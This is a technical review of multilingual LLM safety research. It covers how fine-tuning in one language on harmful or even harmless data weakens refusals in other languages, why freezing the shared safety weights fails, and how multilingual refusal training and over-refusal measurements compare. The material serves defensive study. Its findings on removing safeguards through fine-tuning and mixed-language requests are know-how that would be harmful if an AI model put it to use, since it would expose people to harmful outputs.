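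Some of the compliance measured on machine-translated benchmarks such as PolyRefuse may come from the translation and not from the language. Llama's compliance in Hindi rose from 15% after one translation to 48% after the text was translated back into English and then into Hindi again. Either the awkward phrasing makes the harm harder for the model to detect, or the request has lost some of its harmful meaning. Tests with requests written by native speakers would show how much of the compliance is due to translation.

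Mixed-language requests are the most informative for token anchors. Because most of the request is in English, the model will probably reply in English. Its English refusals are well practised, and the tokenizer keeps their words intact. Yet Llama complied with 82% of harmful requests when only the harmful words were in Yoruba, and with 85% when they were in Zulu. An English word list or a five-token window could be applied to the reply without difficulty, but neither can make up for the model's failure to recognise that a request is harmful.

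## Fine-tuning in one language and testing in others

If a model uses much of the same refusal mechanism across languages, fine-tuning that damages the mechanism in one language should also damage it in others. People often fine-tune a model in one language and may never test another, so they could miss the damage. Two studies measured how far the damage spreads, and their results seem to conflict. Harmful training data made models unsafe in every language tested, while harmless data made some models less safe and others safer.

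### Harmful training data

Poppi, Yong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks*, studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2-7B-Instruct, both now old. They fine-tuned copies of each model on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers, using a single language for each copy. They tested the copies in English, French, Italian, Russian, Chinese, Arabic, Hindi, Bengali and Tagalog. A reply counted as a violation only if two other models both labelled it harmful.

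Violations rose steeply in all nine languages, even when the training data were in only one. After fine-tuning on English data, Llama's violation rate rose from 1.0% to 58.4% in Italian and from 0.3% to 55.2% in Arabic. The table shows Qwen's rates, including those from two further experiments on its weights.

| Version of Qwen-2-7B | English | Italian | Chinese | Bengali | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
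| Original | 0.0% | 6.1% | 0.0% | 9.0% | 3.4% |
| Fine-tuned on harmful English data | 50.8% | 50.2% | 48.6% | 40.0% | 42.5% |
| Original with only the shared weights replaced | 31.7% | 22.5% | 20.0% | 29.8% | 23.8% |
| The same, after fine-tuning with the first set of shared weights frozen | 30.5% | 23.2% | 16.2% | 30.8% | 17.5% |

The fine-tuned models still functioned. Qwen's scores on a multilingual knowledge test stayed within four points of the original in four of these languages, but fell from 50.5 to 42.0 in Bengali. The training language was not always the worst affected. The copy of Qwen trained on Chinese data gave more harmful replies in English than in Chinese.

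### Weights that languages share

Poppi and colleagues explain the spread by arguing that models store safety information in a form that doesn't depend on the language. To test this, they gave every weight a score:

importance = |change in the weight during fine-tuning × slope of the loss for that weight|

The loss is high when the model assigns a harmful answer a low probability. A weight therefore gets a high score only if fine-tuning changed it and the probability of harmful answers depends on it. Replacing the highest-scoring 20% of the original model's weights with their fine-tuned values made that model about as unsafe as the fully fine-tuned one.

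The researchers then calculated the scores separately with harmful examples in each language and compared the top-scoring 20% of weights. For the Qwen model trained on English data, the English selection shared 90.5% of its weights with the Italian one and 61.5% with the Arabic one. Harmless English examples, which shared 36.2%, give a fairer comparison than the 20% expected from random selections, because all the scores for a given model include the same weight changes, so even unrelated examples would select many of the same weights.

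On Llama, the evidence depends on the training language. After English training, the selections for all the languages overlapped by about 99%, compared with 49.5% for harmless examples. After French or Hindi training, they overlapped by 67% to 71%, compared with 51% to 53% for harmless examples.

In Qwen, 45.8% of the selected weights, or about 9% of the whole model, were common to all five languages. Replacing only these shared weights produced 37% to 67% of the increase in violations that full fine-tuning caused, depending on the language. The shared weights therefore explain a good part of the spread, but not all of it.

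Safety can also fail outside these shared weights. When Poppi and colleagues froze them and repeated the fine-tuning, the model became unsafe through a second set of weights that didn't overlap with the first. Replacing only this new set had almost the same effect. So a developer can't protect a model just by finding its safety weights and locking them.

Locating the parts of a model that seem to carry safety may be more useful for repairing the model than for protecting it. In *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) review 50 studies and describe several methods that edit or transplant those parts. *Who Bridges Safety?* instead directs further training at the pathways that languages share. After this training, the model refused a harmful Swahili request with "Sina uwezo", roughly "I do not have the ability", and it refused harmless requests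 about as rarely as before. Such repairs can work even though later fine-tuning could undo them in another way.

### Harmless training data

Hawkins and colleagues studied fine-tuning on harmless data. They generated 1,000 everyday prompts and answers in English, checked by hand that none concerned safety, and translated them into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog. They fine-tuned two small models from each of the Gemma-3, Llama-3.2 and Qwen3 families in each of the nine languages, with three random seeds and two training lengths, producing 324 models. They also included the six original models and 27 models fine-tuned with other settings, for a total of 357.

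They tested each model in English and in the language of its training data, and translated non-English replies into English for the judge. The table shows how often three of the models complied with harmful requests before and after one pass through the training data.

| Model | Training language | English requests | Requests in the training language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | English | 30.2% → 65.5% | – |
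| Gemma-3-1B | Portuguese | 30.2% → 72.0% | 17.7% → 60.3% |
| Gemma-3-1B | Hindi | 30.2% → 76.8% | 16.6% → 42.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | English | 34.5% → 38.4% | – |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Portuguese | 34.5% → 49.5% | 13.2% → 25.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Hindi | 34.5% → 50.5% | 23.0% → 13.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | English | 83.2% → 69.8% | – |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Portuguese | 83.2% → 72.5% | 65.7% → 43.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Hindi | 83.2% → 36.5% | 42.3% → 4.8% |

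Fine-tuning on the same Hindi examples raised compliance with English requests by 47 points in Gemma and lowered it by 47 points in Qwen. Qwen probably did not become safer, because it also became less likely to answer harmless requests, which Hawkins and colleagues read as a sign of collapse.

After fine-tuning on Portuguese, Gemma-3-4B complied with four times as many harmful Portuguese requests as before. Fine-tuning on English barely changed how often it complied with harmful English requests, and fine-tuning on other languages generally made it comply with fewer of them. A developer who tested the Portuguese version only in English could therefore conclude that it was at least as safe as the original.

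In two thirds of cases, training and testing in another language changed compliance by a larger factor than training and testing in English. Hawkins and colleagues call this amplification, and the term covers decreases too. Where English training lowered compliance, training in other languages often lowered it further. But the factor depends on compliance before training, which was usually lower outside English. For example, Hindi training multiplied Gemma-3-1B's compliance in Hindi by 2.5, while English training multiplied its compliance in English by 2.2, yet the increase was 25 percentage points in Hindi and 35 in English.

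The low starting rates are odd, since larger models usually comply more often outside English. A very small model may fail to write a usable answer in Hindi, and the judge would not count that as compliance. Training on Hindi text could then raise compliance just by improving the model's Hindi. But general ability doesn't explain the whole pattern, because Llama-3.2-1B complied with more harmful English requests after training even as its scores on a short knowledge test fell.

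### Small internal changes with large effects

To look for a cause inside the models, Hawkins and colleagues computed a safety direction from the average activations for 44 harmful and 44 ordinary English prompts, then measured how far each round of fine-tuning moved it. English training moved the direction the most in five of the six models, yet it often changed compliance the least.

The paper proposes that a small displacement leaves a model uncertain about a request, and that model families resolve this uncertainty differently. After small displacements, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B tended to refuse more, while both Llama models complied more. At larger displacements, behaviour moved back towards the original. Gemma-3-1B and Qwen3-0.6B showed no consistent relationship between displacement and behaviour.

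This is a correlation across training languages, so it doesn't show that a small displacement causes the change in behaviour, and another of their experiments suggests that it doesn't. With gentler training settings, Llama-3.2-1B's compliance with English requests rose to 35.0% after English training, 42.1% after Portuguese and 43.0% after Hindi, all lower than with the stronger settings. If small displacements made Llama comply, gentler training should have raised compliance more, assuming that it displaced the direction less.

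### Why both results can hold

Every example in a harmful dataset trains the model to answer a request it would have refused. The updates therefore all weaken refusal, and they affect other languages through shared weights. After Qwen-2 was trained in English, its violation rates in five languages were all between 40% and 51%.

Fine-tuning on harmless examples teaches the model a style of answering or makes it more fluent in a language. Any change in its refusals is a side effect, whereas harmful fine-tuning removes safety deliberately. The side effect can still carry over to other languages, as when Hindi training altered responses to English requests, but whether refusals increase or decrease depends on the model.

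The two studies also differ in model size and in how they measure harm. Poppi and colleagues counted replies that two judges considered harmful, while Hawkins and colleagues counted compliance. Size alone probably doesn't explain the mixed results of harmless training. In a smaller test with English and Hindi data, compliance fell in Qwen models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. But Llama-3.1-8B, which harmful data had made unsafe in every language, complied with more harmful English requests.

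Hawkins and colleagues did not test how training in one non-English language affects responses in another, such as by training in Hindi and testing on Greek requests. The claim that harmless training has mixed effects across languages therefore covers only English and the training language.

### Adapting a model to a new language

Many developers fine-tune a model to improve it in a particular language. Poppi and colleagues tested one such model, Defne-llama3.1-8B, which open-source developers made by training Llama 3.1 further on Turkish instructions. Its violation rate was 2.9% in Turkish and 0.9% in English. Replacing the shared weights with values from an unsafe Llama raised these rates to 19.4% and 25.7%, although the researchers had found the shared weights without using Turkish. The Turkish training had apparently left the model's safety mechanism largely unchanged.

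Other adapted models became less safe without being trained on any harmful data. *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (Shin and Hwang, 2026) trained separate copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on 70,000 to 80,000 instructions in Korean, Bengali, Swahili or Telugu. It then tested each copy on harmful requests in the same language, using Gemma 3 to judge the responses.

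| Language | Llama-3.1-8B: unsafe replies before and after | Qwen3-8B: unsafe replies before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Korean | 37.8% → 57.9% | 10.7% → 44.6% |
| Bengali | 42.8% → 50.0% | 32.0% → 36.8% |
| Swahili | 55.9% → 58.5% | 72.9% → 73.4% |
| Telugu | 47.4% → 49.3% | 50.0% → 52.8% |

With a second judge, Qwen3Guard, the increases were also large in Korean, but there was almost none for Llama in Bengali. Qwen3Guard rated far fewer Swahili replies unsafe, 14.7% for the original Llama compared with 55.9% under the first judge. The changes are therefore more informative than the absolute rates, which also differ between studies. Poppi and colleagues reported a violation rate of 9.5% for the same Llama in Bengali, probably in part because both of their judges had to agree.

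The large increase in Korean has at least two possible explanations. Shin and Hwang trained the Korean version of Llama with a learning rate six times as high as for Bengali or Telugu, so its weights probably moved further. For Qwen, they used the same rate for all three languages, and Korean still had by far the largest increase. But Qwen was much safer in Korean to begin with, which left more room for an increase.

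To repair the adapted models, Shin and Hwang trained another copy on English safety examples and compared how much safety training and language training had changed each layer. They used the safety model's layer if safety training had changed it relatively more, kept the adapted layer if language training had, and averaged the two otherwise. This lowered the rate of unsafe replies in Korean to 12.8% on Llama and 6.4% on Qwen. It did little in Swahili, the language in which both models had been least safe, reducing Llama's rate only to 48.8% and leaving Qwen's at 74.3%.

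Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025), in *Tongue-Tied*, found that training a Llama 3 model on harmless data in a language entirely new to it also weakened its refusals. They also found that, in the late layers, the model's safe replies leaned more towards English tokens than its unsafe ones did. Lemofouet and colleagues base their review's discussion of this risk on that study alone.

### Adding tokens for the new language

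None of these studies reports a change to the tokenizer. Developers who adapt a model often do change it, because a language that the tokenizer splits into many pieces is slow and expensive to use. Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2024), in *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data*, added 10,000 tokens to Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B for each of seven languages, including Amharic, Bengali and Telugu. They used this procedure:

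1. **Choosing tokens.** They trained a new tokenizer on text in the language and took its most frequent tokens that the model lacked.
2. **Setting starting values.** Each new token received the average of the vectors of the old tokens that it replaced.
3. **Further training.** The model learned to continue ordinary text in the language, without the chat format.
4. **Restoring chat abilities.** They merged the result with the original chat model and copied back the original vectors of the special tokens that structure a conversation.

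The new tokens could make some anchors easier to use. On Qwen2.5, Amharic took about 3.5 times as many steps without the new tokens, so a five-token window would cover as much Amharic text as about 17 of the old tokens. A refusal word that used to take several tokens might now take only one, which would satisfy J-Anchor's rule.

But the model has never learned to refuse with the new tokens. A token's score depends on its vector, so a new token whose vector is the average of its pieces' vectors starts with the average of their scores. In an invented example, a model about to refuse in Korean gives 죄 a score of 8 and the two pieces that complete 죄송합니다 ("I'm sorry") scores of 1 and 0, because neither would normally start a sentence. A new token for the whole word would then start with a score of 3, making it about 150 times less probable than 죄. The model could still begin its apology with 죄,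 but in further training the apology would appear as one token, mostly in text with no harmful requests. The model might or might not learn to use that token for refusals.

The position-weighted loss has a more basic problem: it requires the original model's probability for each early token, which doesn't exist for tokens added to the vocabulary later. A developer could instead multiply the original model's probabilities for the smaller tokens that make up the new one. If these were 0.9, 0.95 and 0.98, the new token would get 0.84. The developer could also use the extended model as the reference, but the loss would then preserve any damage from the extension.

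Fine-tuning in one language can also damage special tokens, which belong to no language. When Yamaguchi and colleagues left out the step that copied back the special tokens' vectors, Llama's average accuracy fell from 47% to 39% on a test of following English instructions and from 58% to 37% on school mathematics. The assistant header, which tends to trigger refusals, consists partly of special tokens, so changes to their vectors could also weaken refusals and defences that reinsert the header.

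Yamaguchi and colleagues ran three safety tests, and the adapted models usually did better than the originals. The tests measure whether a model picks true answers and whether it assigns higher probability to harmless sentences than to hateful ones. A model could improve on both measures and still refuse fewer harmful requests.

There seems to be no published comparison of refusals before and after a vocabulary extension. One would be fairly easy to make, because Yamaguchi and colleagues have released their adapted models and also trained versions on the same text without new tokens. Giving all versions the Bengali requests from MultiJail would separate the effect of the new tokens from that of the training.

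### Limiting early tokens in one language

Languages' safety weights overlap, which supports the idea that applying the position-weighted loss to English data would indirectly protect other languages. Unlike freezing weights, the loss resists changes in the opening tokens regardless of which weights cause them. But the protection would probably be weaker outside English, because the shared weights accounted for only part of the spread in Qwen.

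The effect of the loss is harder to predict when the training data are harmless. When Portuguese training makes a model comply more in Portuguese, the loss acts on the affected language and could help if the cause is a change in how replies begin. Hindi training can also make Llama comply more in English, but there the loss acts only on Hindi openings, so it could help only by making the updates smaller overall, as gentler training did. In a model like Qwen3-0.6B, where training lowered compliance, the loss might keep compliance high.

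An experiment to test these predictions would need three versions of each model: one with ordinary fine-tuning, one with the limit on early tokens, and one with a limit spread evenly over the whole reply. Researchers should adjust the two limits until both versions learn the intended task equally well. They could use harmful English data and the harmless datasets that Hawkins and colleagues released, then test every version in many languages, including some absent from the training data. Wherever ordinary fine-tuning raised the compliance rate, they could calculate the share of the increase that a limit prevented:

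share prevented = (rate without the limit − rate with the limit) / (rate without the limit − rate before fine-tuning)

For example, fine-tuning on harmful English data raised Qwen-2's violation rate from 0% to 50.8% in English and from 9.0% to 40.0% in Bengali. If the early-token limit held the rates to 5% and 30%, it would have prevented 90% of the increase in English but only 32% in Bengali. If the limit spread evenly across tokens also prevented 32% in Bengali but much less than 90% in English, the Bengali protection would come from smaller updates in general, not from the focus on early tokens.

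The researchers would also need to test harmless requests in every language, to detect over-refusal and collapse, and to record the language of each reply. Hawkins and colleagues noticed that their fine-tuned models occasionally answered English requests in the language of the training data. An English keyword list would miss any refusals among those replies.

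## Safety training in English alone and in many languages

Poppi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmful English data weakened refusals in every language they tested. Training a model to refuse harmful requests in English also strengthens refusals in other languages, but often least where they are weakest, so developers may need to include other languages in the training data. English-only training can also make a model refuse harmless requests in other languages while its behaviour in English stays the same.

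### Training refusals back into a model

An ordinary chat model already refuses in many languages, so it is hard to see what further training adds. For this reason, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani started with two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, from which other developers had removed the refusal direction (*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, 2026). These versions gave harmful answers to 59% and 68% of the harmful test requests.

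The RefusEU dataset covers twelve European languages. A model wrote harmful questions directly in each language, following instructions that named a crime and a style such as youth slang. Llama-3.1-70B then wrote a refusal of each question, and a version of Llama with the refusal direction removed wrote a harmful answer. Each language has 2,889 of these response pairs for training and 1,400 questions for testing.

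The training method was DPO, which compares how the probabilities of the two replies have changed:

loss = −log σ(β · (c − r))

Here c is the change in the log-probability of the refusal since training began, r is the same change for the harmful answer, and β is 0.1. The loss falls as c − r increases. The table shows attack success rates after training on different sets of languages. The larger languages are English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese, and the smaller ones are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

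| Training data | Pairs | 8B: larger languages | 8B: smaller languages | 70B: larger languages | 70B: smaller languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| Larger languages | 17,334 | 2.6% | 3.8% | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| All twelve | 34,668 | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

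Training on English pairs alone restored most of the protection in all twelve languages. On the 70B model, however, attack success rates were still 19.8% in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak. Training in all twelve languages lowered these to 1.5% and 0.7%. On the 8B model, the twelve-language mixture had the highest average attack success rate of the four mixtures, 3.5% compared with 2.5% for English alone, although the paper's text describes it as the best for both model sizes.

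The mixture of twelve languages also contained twelve times as many examples as the English set, so some of its advantage on the 70B model may come from the amount of training. Removing the English refusal direction weakens refusals in many languages at once, so English training may only have had to restore a mechanism the models once had. A model that had never learned to refuse in any language might gain less from English data.

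### Safe replies in the wrong language

The 8B model had low rates after English training, but it often failed to reply in the user's language. Only 23.4% of its replies to Slovak requests were in Slovak, down from 73.8% before the training, and only 44.6% of its replies to German requests were in German. The 70B model replied in the user's language almost every time.

Adding languages to the training did not reliably make the model reply in the language of the request. After training on all twelve languages, the 8B model replied to French requests in French only 22.3% of the time. After training on German pairs alone, it replied to German requests in German 17.0% of the time, even though every refusal in its training data was in German.

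DPO may be part of the cause, because it rewards only the gap between the log-probabilities of the two replies. Suppose the log-probability of a German refusal falls by 5 and that of the harmful German answer falls by 45. The gap widens by 40 and the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.02, even though the German refusal has become about 150 times less likely. The lost probability has to go to other replies, and a refusal in English is an obvious candidate. Tracking both log-probabilities during training would show whether this happened.

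Refusing in English can be very effective. Krasnodębska and colleagues also tested seven unmodified models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was the safest, with an attack success rate of at most 1.9% in any of the twelve languages. It almost always refused with the same English sentence, "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." A defence or keyword count based on English refusal words would therefore work for this model even on Latvian prompts.

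A model needs usable examples to learn to refuse in the user's language. Most of the published RefusEU examples open with an apology, such as "Lo siento" in Spanish and "Atvainojos" in Latvian. The Slovak one opens with "Omlouvám sa", which combines the Czech verb for apologising with a Slovak pronoun. If this mix is common in the dataset, a model trained on it would learn to open Slovak refusals partly in Czech, and a developer who collected refusal words from its replies would list the Czech verb as Slovak.

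### The cost to other abilities

Scores on Global MMLU, a multilingual multiple-choice test of general knowledge, barely changed. After training in all twelve languages, the 8B model's average went from 52.4 to 52.0 and the 70B model's from 73.0 to 72.7. The test doesn't measure whether the models can still write good replies.

Krasnodębska and colleagues gave the models 50 short tasks per language, such as rephrasing a text or writing a polite request, and had another model rate the results from 1 to 5. For the 70B model trained in all twelve languages, the average rating for carrying out the task correctly fell from 4.53 to 4.32 in the larger languages and from 4.15 to 3.31 in the smaller ones. The ratings for the 8B model are less trustworthy because, in each of the six smaller languages, its fluency rating before training is identical to its correctness rating, which looks like a copying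 error.

The study didn't measure over-refusal. This is a serious gap because every preferred reply in the training data is a refusal, so nothing in the data discourages a model from refusing harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

### Templates with harmful and harmless versions

Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, include harmless requests from the start. They produce both kinds from the same templates, which also solves a practical problem: well-aligned models often refuse to translate harmful requests. The procedure has five steps, and a second model checks the results along the way:

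1. A model takes a harmful English request and replaces the words that make it harmful with labelled blanks.
2. It translates the remaining text, which is now innocuous, and writes two paraphrases in the target language.
3. It fills the blanks with harmful words in that language, up to five times per template.
4. It fills the blanks with harmless words to create a matching request that a model should answer.
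5. For some templates, it fills the blanks with local organisations, events or groups, so that the request fits the culture.

In an invented example, the template is "How can I get [item] past [person] without being noticed?" The model should refuse if the blanks contain "a pistol" and "airport security", but help if they contain "a birthday cake" and "my flatmate". Because the rest of the wording is identical, the model has to use the words in the blanks to distinguish the two requests.

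The researchers started from 2,500 harmful requests and kept 500 for testing. They expanded the whole set into about 1.8 million requests in 44 languages. A separate test set, built from 200 HarmBench requests, covers 60 languages.

The requests come from templates, but Google's Gemma 4 wrote each refusal and helpful answer, and another model checked them. The trained models therefore don't learn one fixed refusal phrase per language. However, a single model that writes thousands of refusals probably reuses the same openings, as human writers of training data do.

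Neuwinger and colleagues ran supervised fine-tuning on this data and general instructions, then applied DPO to pairs of replies from the fine-tuned model. The next table shows the results for three chat models: Apertus, a Swiss model built for many languages; Olmo, from the Allen Institute for AI; and Llama. Each cell gives the rate before training, after fine-tuning and after DPO.

| Model | Attack success, other languages | Harmless requests refused, English | Harmless requests refused, other languages |
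|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.3% → 3.0% → 1.4% | 20.8% → 10.2% → 6.2% | 10.3% → 13.4% → 6.3% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5% → 4.3% → 2.9% | 10.3% → 10.3% → 10.1% | 2.7% → 28.4% → 19.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9% → 1.7% → 2.0% | 6.4% → 6.4% → 5.8% | 4.5% → 14.1% → 5.3% |

Attack success fell sharply in all three models. Fine-tuning increased over-refusal outside English, and DPO then reversed most of the increase in Llama and all of it in Apertus. Olmo ended up refusing about seven times as many harmless requests in other languages as before, but its English rate hardly changed, so testing over-refusal only in English would have missed the increase.

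Some of Olmo's new refusals may be justified. When native or fluent speakers reviewed a sample of the requests, they agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones. When they disagreed with a "harmless" label, it was often because the softened request still seemed harmful to them.

The training also reduced the models' mathematical ability. On GSM8K, Llama's score fell from 84.0 to 68.5, Olmo's from 83.0 to 76.2 and Apertus's from 63.3 to 51.4. Neuwinger and colleagues suggest that the quality of the general instructions in the training mix may be the cause.

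### Sixteen languages outside the training data

The HarmBench test set includes 16 languages that the training data did not cover, such as Basque, Welsh, Georgian and Zulu. The next table compares them with 43 languages from the training data, before training and after both stages. The over-refusal figures are simple averages of the published rates for each language.

| Model | Attack success, trained languages | Attack success, new languages | Over-refusal, trained languages | Over-refusal, new languages |
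|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.2% → 1.1% | 11.0% → 2.3% | 11.4% → 6.5% | 6.9% → 5.7% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 24.3% → 2.8% | 15.1% → 3.3% | 2.6% → 22.1% | 2.3% → 14.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0% → 2.0% | 16.0% → 2.1% | 4.6% → 4.8% | 4.0% → 6.8% |

The protection carried over almost completely, even to Basque and Georgian, which have no close relatives in the training data. Llama's attack success rate fell from 29.2% to 1.5% in Basque and from 21.3% to 2.2% in Georgian. The transfer is unsurprising for Bosnian, which is very close to Croatian, and for Catalan, which resembles Spanish.

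The weakest results came from African languages. The attack success rate on Apertus fell only from 12.4% to 9.7% in Zulu and from 11.1% to 6.9% in Hausa, neither of which was in the training data. On Olmo, the rate in Amharic rose from 5.8% to 23.1%, even though the training data included Amharic. Perhaps the training made Olmo better at writing Amharic in general, including harmful answers.

Llama's over-refusal rate also rose in languages it had not trained on, for example from 2.9% to 13.3% in Welsh and from 2.7% to 13.3% in Urdu, but stayed almost level in the languages it had trained on. DPO may correct needless refusals best in the languages that its examples cover.

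### A phrase in each language or a general decision

The training helped even in new languages such as Basque, which shows that the models learned something more general about when to refuse than a refusal phrase for each language. However, their refusals may be in another language.

Llama, Olmo and Apertus had already had safety training, so the templates might have strengthened an existing decision rather than taught a new one. But a version of Apertus that started without any chat or safety training gave harmful answers to only 1.5% of non-English requests after both stages, nearly the same as the chat version. That average covers all 59 non-English languages. Even if every harmful answer had come from the 16 new ones, their rate would be only about 5.5%. The training therefore doesn't seem to need earlier English safety training.

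Neuwinger and colleagues compare trained models only with untrained ones, so their results don't show how many languages the training needs. A fair test would also include a model trained on the same number of examples in English alone. The HarmBench test requests come from the same template procedure as the training data, which may make the models look somewhat better than they would on requests that people wrote.

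A developer could use this kind of data to train control tokens by putting the "refuse" and "respond" tokens of Jain and colleagues before these replies, so that the model sees examples of both in 44 languages. Testing the model on the remaining 16 languages would then show whether it learns to produce the tokens in languages where it has seen no examples of them, but nobody appears to have tried this.

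### Training only the parts that languages share

Both methods described so far use thousands of examples. Two related studies use less data and change less than 1% of a model's weights. They find the parts of the network that help it refuse in English, then train only those parts on refusals in several languages.

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Transfers Safety?*, look for safety neurons in the attention weights, where they treat each row or column as a neuron. They switch off one neuron at a time and measure how much the model's output changes. A neuron counts as a safety neuron if it is among the most influential 3% in its layer for harmful requests but not for ordinary ones. They call a safety neuron shared if it meets this test in both English and another language.

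*Who Bridges Safety?* examines connections between feed-forward neurons in neighbouring layers. It keeps a connection if the two neurons are active together more often for harmful requests than for ordinary ones, or if changing one noticeably changes the other. Switching off the pathways shared with English raised attack success on translated AdvBench requests from 32.5% to 91.7% for Qwen3-8B and from 31.4% to 52.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. Switching off the same number of random pathways had almost no effect, so the shared pathways contribute to refusals.

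Both studies translated English refusals into the other languages for training and adjusted only the weights that matter for English safety. They also tried training on the English refusals alone. The table shows attack success rates on MultiJail.

| Model | Parts trained | English data only | English and other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Neurons | 23.5% | 1.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Pathways | 3.9% | 2.3% |
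| Qwen3-8B | Neurons | 21.7% | 8.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | Pathways | 23.4% | 8.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Neurons | 11.0% | 2.2% |

Adding other languages helped in every case. In the study that trained neurons, English data alone made Gemma much less safe, raising its rate well above the original 10.9%. In the study that trained pathways, English data alone lowered Gemma's rate from 12.3% to 3.9%. Even though the studies trained different weights, this is a surprisingly large difference in the effect of English refusals on the same model.

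Safety training doesn't always need examples in the target language. When *Who Bridges Safety?* left one language at a time out of Gemma's training, attack success in the omitted language fell from 10.1% to 3.9%, averaged over five languages. The rate fell from 10.2% to 1.9% in Korean, but only from 13.0% to 7.3% in Bengali.

Choosing which pathways to train mattered much more on Qwen than on Llama. On Llama, training random pathways on the same data lowered attack success from 31.9% to 9.0%, about 85% of the improvement from training the selected pathways, so most of the benefit came from the data. On Qwen, attack success was 26.9% after training random pathways and 8.3% after training the selected ones.

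### Why data in the weaker language helps

*Who Bridges Safety?* also gives a mathematical reason for adding data in weaker languages. It estimates how one small training step changes the loss in a language such as Swahili:

change in Swahili loss ≈ −η · (s · e + α · (s · s))

Here e and s are the slopes of the English and Swahili losses with respect to the shared parameters, η is the step size, and α is the weight on Swahili examples in training. With English data alone, α is zero, so the Swahili loss falls only to the extent that its slopes agree with the English ones.

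In an invented case with two shared weights, e is (2, 0) and s is (0.5, 2). Then s · e is 0.5 × 2 + 2 × 0, or 1, and s · s is 4.25. An English step lowers the Swahili loss by η, while a step with both languages, equally weighted, lowers it by 5.25η. If s were (−0.5, 2) instead, an English step would raise the Swahili loss by η, but a step with both languages would still lower it by 3.25η.

The second term can never be negative, so examples in a language lower its own loss if the training steps are small and few weights outside the language's own pathways affect its refusals. A lower loss means that refusals have become more likely after harmful requests, but they could also have become more likely after harmless ones.

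### How the approaches compare

The next table compares the approaches for 8-billion-parameter models from the Llama 3.1 family. The RefusEU figures are for training in all twelve languages.

| Approach | Safety data | Attack success before and after | Test of borderline harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefusEU | 2,889 pairs in each of 12 languages | 59.4% → 3.5% | None |
| Templates | 2,000 English requests expanded into 44 languages | 15.9% → 2.0% | English and 59 other languages |
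| Shared neurons | 802 English refusals, translated into each language | 29.4% → 3.4% | A few examples |
| Shared pathways | English refusals, translated into each language | 34.9% → 4.6% | English only |

Training shared neurons or pathways takes the least refusal data, but both methods also need 802 harmful requests and 1,000 ordinary ones in each language to locate the shared parts. Recalibrating a model's internal refusal signal takes far less data, only 32 requests of each kind, but the model still failed to refuse many harmful requests.

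The reductions can't be ranked because the tests and judges differ. Even on the same test, MultiJail, results vary widely. *Who Bridges Safety?* reports an attack success rate of 34.9% for the original Llama in five languages, with GPT-4o as the judge. Neuwinger and colleagues report 3.3% for the same model, averaged over nine non-English languages, with an OpenAI safety classifier as the judge. The choice of languages can't explain a tenfold gap, since both sets include Chinese, Korean, Bengali and Swahili.

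*Who Bridges Safety?* also compared GPT-4o with another classifier, Llama Guard 3. The two classifiers agreed on 97% of replies in English but only 67% in Bengali and 65% in Swahili. Differences of a few percentage points between methods in those languages therefore mean little.

Neuwinger and colleagues compared two of the approaches on the same test with the same judge. On MultiJail outside English, Llama's rate of harmful responses fell to 0.9% with the templates and to 0.0% with a public version trained on RefusEU. That version had no training examples in Bengali, Swahili or Javanese, so refusals learned from European languages seem to have transferred to very different languages. But the comparison included no harmless requests, so over-refusal may explain part of the result.

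It is just as uncertain whether the methods that train shared parts cause over-refusal. Zhang and colleagues show only that their model still answers a few harmless requests, such as one for a "chocolate bomb" dessert. On the English test XSTest, training the shared pathways lowered needless refusals from 6.4% to 4.0% for Llama but raised them from 1.6% to 5.6% for Qwen. In other languages, *Who Bridges Safety?* counted refusals only on general knowledge questions, which rarely resemble harmful requests. Neither test would have detected an increase like Olmo's, which appeared only outside English and only on borderline requests.
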